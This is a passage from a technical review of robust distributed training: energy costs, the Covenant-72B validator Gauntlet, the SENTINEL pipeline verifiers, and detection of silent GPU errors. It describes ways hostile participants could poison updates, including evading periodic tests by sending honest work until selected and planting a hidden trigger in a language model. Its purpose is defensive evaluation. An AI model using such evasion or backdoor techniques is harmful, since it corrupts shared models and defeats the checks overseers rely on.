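Extra training rounds raise every component of energy use by the same proportion, so if noise or differing data makes robust training take 1.8 times as many rounds, it uses 1.8 times as much energy. Kardam avoids waiting, but it discards some gradients, which raises the computing energy per accepted gradient by 24 to 39 per cent. One BTARD spot check per step adds only about 5 per cent to the gradient computation.

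### Power measurements from ordinary federated learning

Measurements of ordinary federated learning can replace some of these assumed values. *A First Look into the Carbon Footprint of Federated Learning* (Qiu, Parcollet and colleagues, 2021) reports the power drawn by participants of two kinds, both small NVIDIA computers like those built into cars and other devices. They drew 1.35 and 2.25 watts when idle, and 4.7 and 6.3 watts when training on CIFAR-10, so idle power was 29 and 36 per cent of training power, close to the third assumed above.

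This share depends heavily on the task. It was about a fifth for speech recognition, which kept the processors busy, but 56 and 83 per cent for a small handwriting model that used little of their capacity. Across these tasks, 30 per cent of extra waiting would raise the energy used on the devices by 6 to 25 per cent. Processors that switch off while waiting would use less energy. Savazzi and colleagues model a form of federated learning in which unused devices go into deep sleep. Each round then uses less energy, though training needs more rounds.

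Qiu and colleagues calculated the energy used for communication, rather than measuring it, from typical internet speeds, the power of a home router and the idle power of the waiting device. The energy per bit can be derived from their published emissions. On CIFAR-10, with data that differed between devices, one method needed 1,800 rounds with ten devices in each. At British carbon rates, the reported 273 grams of carbon dioxide correspond to 971 watt-hours, of which training used only 19. Sending a model of roughly 45 MB back and forth 18,000 times used the other 952. That is about 0.6 watt-hours per gigabyte, or 0.26 microjoules per bit. The same calculation for France gives about 0.2 watt-hours per gigabyte.

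A test on ImageNet used nearly the same model, but each device processed far more images per round. The table gives the energy each device used per round in both tests, along with estimates of how two forms of protection would change it.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 4 J | 3,080 J |
| Communication | 190 J | 190 J |
| Increase if traffic doubles | 98 per cent | 6 per cent |
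| Increase if devices do nine times the calculation | 16 per cent | 750 per cent |

Repeated calculation therefore raises energy almost in proportion only when calculation already uses most of it. On CIFAR-10, sending every model and update twice would cost six times as much extra energy as calculating every update nine times. On ImageNet, the repeated calculation would be over a hundred times more expensive than the extra traffic. (Both estimates ignore the problem of giving several participants the same private data.)

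Qiu and colleagues found the same trade-off. Training always needed fewer rounds when each device made five passes through its data per round instead of one. With the CIFAR-10 method described above, the extra passes roughly halved emissions in Britain, from 273 grams to 131. On ImageNet they raised emissions from 866 grams to 1,388, because the extra computation used more energy than the shorter run saved.

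The number of rounds also had a large effect on emissions. With five passes per round and plain averaging, CIFAR-10 training took 180 rounds when the devices had similar data and 580 when their data differed, and emissions rose in the same proportion. A robust rule that needs more rounds on differing data would raise emissions further, even if its own calculations used almost no electricity.

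## Evidence from large language model training

Covenant-72B, the language model that volunteers trained over the internet, has 72.7 billion parameters, over 500 times as many as the largest network in the Garfield tests. Reports on training at this scale describe different protections from the robust rules covered so far. For Covenant-72B, a validator screened the updates that participants sent. Data-centre operators search for faulty chips, remove them and restart from a saved copy of the model.

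### How Covenant-72B exchanged updates

Each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, enough to hold the whole model. They trained with SparseLoCo, a method that exchanges updates rarely and compresses them heavily. Each round had four steps:

1. Every participant started from the same model and ran 30 ordinary training steps on its own text, which took 20 minutes.
2. It subtracted its new parameters from the old ones. The difference, called a pseudo-gradient, was its update.
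3. It compressed the update and uploaded it to cloud storage.
4. The validator chose up to 20 updates. Every participant downloaded them, averaged them and applied the average to its copy of the model.

For each block of 4,096 parameters, a participant sent only the 64 largest entries, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146, and a full update from 291 GB to 2 GB. Error feedback carried the omitted entries over to later rounds.

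With 20 participants, communication took an average of 70 seconds per round, so the GPUs were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues give, which are at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, uploading 2 GB would take more than two minutes and downloading the other 19 updates would take ten, so the GPUs would be computing only about 61 per cent of the time. The reported time would roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs separately.

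INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet, trained a 10-billion-parameter model. It admitted only approved participants, who had at most 112 GPUs between them. They computed for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then synchronised for 8.3 minutes, so utilisation was 82.1 per cent. Covenant-72B's advantage comes from compression, since INTELLECT-1 sent a full byte per parameter.

INTELLECT-1 also combined its updates by all-reduce, which mixes them before anyone can inspect them. That is reasonable when the organisers have vetted every participant. SparseLoCo's updates are small enough for every participant to download each one separately, so a validator can also test each one individually.

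### Gauntlet's checks

The screening system, Gauntlet, first ran in a smaller open project that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, score an update by how much it lowers the loss:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current model, Δ is the participant's update, β is a small step size and L(θ, D) is the model's loss on D, a random sample of text. A harmful update gets a negative score. Scores vary widely from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank the participants it tests in the same round. It uses OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, to combine these rankings over time.

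The validator also assigns each participant its own text to train on and calculates a second score on that text. A participant's update should improve the loss more on its assigned text than on random text if it did the work, but about equally on both if it copied somebody else's update. The validator keeps a running average of which score was higher and multiplies it by the participant's rating, so a copier's total ends up near zero.

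More participants go through checks that take less compute in each round. Their updates must arrive on time and in the right format, and a few of their parameters must match the validator's model to within about three updates. Each failure cuts the running average by a quarter.

In the smaller run, the validator gave the full test to five participants per round and averaged the updates of the 15 with the highest total scores. If the validator also tested five per round for Covenant-72B, which had about 24 active participants, each would face a test roughly once in five rounds. An attacker could do honest work until selected, then send harmful updates until the next test. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad update can do damage before the validator lowers the sender's score, and that the tests may miss some malicious behaviour entirely. A hidden trigger is a likely example,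 because an update can plant one while lowering the loss on ordinary text.

Rescaling updates relative to their median length, as the Covenant-72B run did, limits the harm any one update can do. If 17 updates have equal length, one attacker can move the average by at most 6 per cent of that length, and four working together can move it by at most 24 per cent. They can do this in every round for which the validator selects them. No theorem limits the total damage for a given number of attackers, so Gauntlet has no equivalent of a proven robustness coefficient.

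Lidin and colleagues say that many of the more sophisticated Byzantine-tolerant methods add significant overhead or slow training down. A robust rule would have needed no extra downloads here, since every participant already downloads the separate updates, but compression would have been an obstacle. With 17 updates, the median for a parameter is zero unless at least nine participants send a value for it. Each participant sends only one entry in 64, so at most 3 per cent of parameters could have a nonzero median.

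The validator itself needs to be trustworthy. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain on which several validators stake money that they can lose if they score dishonestly. But in the 2025 version, the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of updates to average, so a dishonest one could have selected only its accomplices' updates.

Neither paper reports how much computation the validator uses, though the amount is probably small. Calculating a loss takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training. If the validator tests an update on 100,000 tokens of assigned text and 100,000 of random text, running the model on both before and after the update, it uses 800,000 operations per parameter. The participant used about 71 million per parameter to train on 11.8 million tokens over 30 steps. One test would take about 1 per cent of the computation used to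 produce the update, and five tests per round would take 0.3 per cent of the computation used by 17 participants. The validator also needs several GPUs to hold the model.

### Unused work and benchmark scores

An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 updates were applied to the model, so participants computed 1.44 updates for each one used. The organisers capped the number used at 20 so that spare participants could immediately replace any that left, which is a form of crash tolerance. The cap accounts for at least 4.4 of the 7.5 unused updates. Screening accounts for at most 3.1, or 13 per cent of submissions, and some of those may have been rightly rejected as copies or faulty work.

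The table compares the finished model with INTELLECT-1 and two models trained in data centres. Training operations are 6 × parameters × tokens.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where trained | Internet, approved participants | Internet, open to anyone | Data centre | Data centre |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
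| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training operations | 0.6 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 44.8% | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 70.3% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.3% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 32.7% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |

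Covenant-72B did about as well as K2 with slightly less computation. Its lead on MMLU depends on the last 1.3 per cent of its training text, a selected mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. Before training on that mixture, it scored 62.5 per cent, below both centrally trained models. The models also used different data and training recipes, as Lidin and colleagues point out, so the table can't show whether open participation or screening reduced accuracy.

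The 1.2-billion-parameter run had a closer comparison, a model of the same size that Lidin and colleagues trained centrally for the same number of steps. The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. But participants in the open run could process as much text as they liked. They used an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the central run, and extra text could have hidden a loss of accuracy.

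Covenant-72B is still small compared with leading models. Meta trained Llama 3, a 405-billion-parameter model from 2024, on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and published failure statistics for 54 days of the run. At 400 trillion operations per second each, the GPUs would have performed about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in those 54 days alone, about 60 times Covenant-72B's total. Clusters have since grown, and Wan and colleagues mention one at xAI with 100,000 GPUs.

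The run shows that an open project can train a competent model of this size with at least 70 different participants joining and leaving. It is much weaker evidence of resistance to attack, because Lidin and colleagues report no planned attack on the run, and nobody knows how many participants, if any, were hostile. Their simulations of Gauntlet's rating covered only a participant that processed twice as much text as usual and one that had fallen three steps behind. The rating distinguished both from an ordinary participant, but neither was trying to manipulate its rating.

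### When a model's layers are on different machines

Requiring eight B200s excludes most volunteers. Pipeline parallelism lowers the requirement by splitting the model into stages, each a group of consecutive layers on a different machine. The first stage processes some text and sends its outputs, called activations, to the second, and so on to the last. Gradients then travel through the stages in reverse order.

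A robust rule needs several estimates of the same quantity, most of them from honest machines. A machine in the middle of a pipeline receives only one set of activations for its batch, so it has no others to compare them with. If those activations are wrong, the error passes to every later stage, and the gradients of all the stages are wrong too.

A robust rule can compare gradients from several copies of the pipeline running side by side, but most of the copies may contain a Byzantine machine. If each copy has 13 stages on volunteers' machines and a quarter of those machines are Byzantine, the chance that all 13 in one copy are honest is 0.75¹³, or 2.4 per cent. Almost all the gradients could then be corrupted, even though three-quarters of the machines are honest.

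*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through it, and compares every new message with that average on four measures, including the typical size of the difference and the share of entries whose sign has flipped. The limits for these measures are set from the spread of recent normal messages, and the target is to flag fewer than 1 per cent of honest ones.

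When a verifier flags a message, it alerts the verifiers further along the pipeline so that they don't attribute the error to honest machines that received it. The machines in the affected copy of the pipeline get the running average of past gradients instead of new ones. The verifier bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if a message exceeds the limit by a factor of 100. A violation expires after 100 steps without a new one.

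Most of the tests used a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 128 workers, arranged as eight copies of 16 stages. The workers in the first stage and the last two were always honest. In each of the other 13 stages, two of the eight workers were malicious. Without an attack, the model reached a loss of 3.82 after 5,000 steps.

| Attack | Malicious workers caught | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL |
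|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero activations | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Subtle noise in activations | 100% | 7.68 | 3.83 |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 79% | 4.18 | 3.94 |
| Reversed gradients | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 1 per cent of gradient signs flipped at random | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined training, usually within about seven steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that attacks which escape detection have little effect. The last two rows only partly support this, since a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means that perplexity is about 18 per cent higher.

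SENTINEL had mixed results on larger models. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, it missed every worker that added noise to its activations. When the malicious workers sent old activations, it caught them all, but more than 60 per cent of the workers it banned were honest. On a model with 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, it caught 69 per cent of the malicious workers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 for an unattacked model.

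The method and its theory assume that fewer than half the workers at each stage are malicious, and the experiments ensured this by fixing the number of malicious workers per stage. If a quarter of all workers are malicious and workers join stages at random, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one of 13 stages, each with eight workers, has four or more malicious workers. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment is safe when there are enough workers per stage, but with 16 stages and a 1 per cent chance of failure, their formula gives no guarantee with fewer than 15 workers per stage.

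Checking takes little computation, because a verifier only updates averages and measures distances. Dolatabadi and colleagues report a throughput of 12,966 tokens per second with SENTINEL, compared with 6,483 if half the workers repeated the other half's calculations. This comparison doesn't show how much slower SENTINEL is than unverified training. At the cloud prices they give, $0.154 an hour for a verifier and $1.212 for a worker, the 32 verifiers in their test over a real network would add about 3 per cent to the bill for 128 workers. SWARM, the software in that test, already used trusted machines to route messages, so verification would add less than that.

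SENTINEL doesn't check the step in which copies of a stage average their parameter gradients, so Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest using an ordinary robust rule there. Adding Krum or Bulyan raised the loss by about 0.05 in a test with mixed attacks. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) handles only crashes in training a model split by layers, by rerouting data around missing machines.

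### Silent errors in data centres

Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that these made up 1.4 per cent of unexpected GPU interruptions. The 54 days amount to 21 million GPU-hours, or 3.5 million for each interruption caused by silent data corruption. The 18 incidents that ByteDance detected equate to one per 1.9 million GPU-hours.

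The two rates measure different things, because Meta's counts only errors that stopped the job, while most of ByteDance's incidents caused no visible failure. Checking only for crashes and sudden jumps in the loss could therefore miss most of a run's silent errors.

These errors are also hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU and estimated that about two results in a billion were wrong. The errors appeared only when the input numbers fell within certain ranges. *SDCs in the Wild* examined 23 defective GPUs and found that some made an error in every replay of the work that had exposed them, and others in only one replay in 100 million. In the same study, only a quarter of the defects showed up before deployment and 40 per cent appeared around a year after it, so testing new hardware isn't enough.

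### Detecting faults and restarting

ByteDance's detection system, AEGIS, checks for errors during training by adding checksums to some matrix multiplications and comparing results that training software already calculates twice to save memory. If a checksum looks wrong, AEGIS saves a small part of the calculation and repeats it when the GPU would otherwise be idle. Once it confirms an error, operators can remove the GPU and restart from the last saved copy of the model.

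AEGIS slowed production training jobs on around 10,000 GPUs by 0.86 per cent. It kept the overhead that low by checking only a sample of the multiplications. When it checked every multiplication, it slowed training by at most 2.6 per cent in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs. Of eight machines with known faults, AEGIS detected all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests detected two.

A second ByteDance system, SDCHUNTER, runs after something has gone wrong. It divides the pipeline copies into two sets, gives both the same data and compares short fingerprints of their results to identify the faulty group of machines. Training resumes without that group, usually within an hour, while engineers look for the individual GPU. The method requires healthy GPUs to give identical results. ByteDance's deterministic software ensures this and changes the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent, so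 exact comparison need not be slow when one company controls all the hardware and software.

Two smaller studies try to avoid returning to a saved copy. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for unusually sized parameter updates and repeat only the latest step when they find one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues repeat one part of the attention calculation, where errors do lasting damage but are hard to detect later. For other parts, their software compares the signal's growth on each worker with the median for the other workers, using a robust statistic to detect faults rather than to replace the average. Their overhead was 1.65 to 6.76 per cent on models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. Both studies used artificial faults.

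By ByteDance's figures, a run on 10,000 GPUs has an incident about every eight days. If each one meant two hours of lost work and restarting, the total would be 1 per cent of the run, or about 2 per cent with AEGIS's detection overhead. The loss would be greater if an error went unnoticed long enough to enter the saved copies.

Robust aggregation need not add much overhead under these conditions. If a job has 128 copies of the model and must tolerate one bad copy, a trimmed mean would discard two of the 128 values for each parameter. With shared training data, this would barely affect accuracy. Aggregating in slices would keep traffic close to that of all-reduce, although each worker would need memory for 128 separate sets of values.

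The stronger argument for detection is that it removes the cause. All the faults that AEGIS confirmed recurred on the same GPUs. As operators removed those GPUs, the number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to 5 in the second. A trimmed mean would leave a defective GPU running and wouldn't identify it. It would also let through errors smaller than the normal differences between gradients, such as those from one GPU in *SDCs in the Wild* whose results were off by less than 0.001.

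Operators can use detection because they own the machines and the data, so they can repeat any calculation, and because a defective chip doesn't adapt to avoid the checks. A robust rule would still have the advantage of limiting the damage from a large error in the step where it occurs, even if the error is in a calculation that the detector doesn't check. AEGIS missed one faulty GPU because the error occurred outside the layers it was monitoring.
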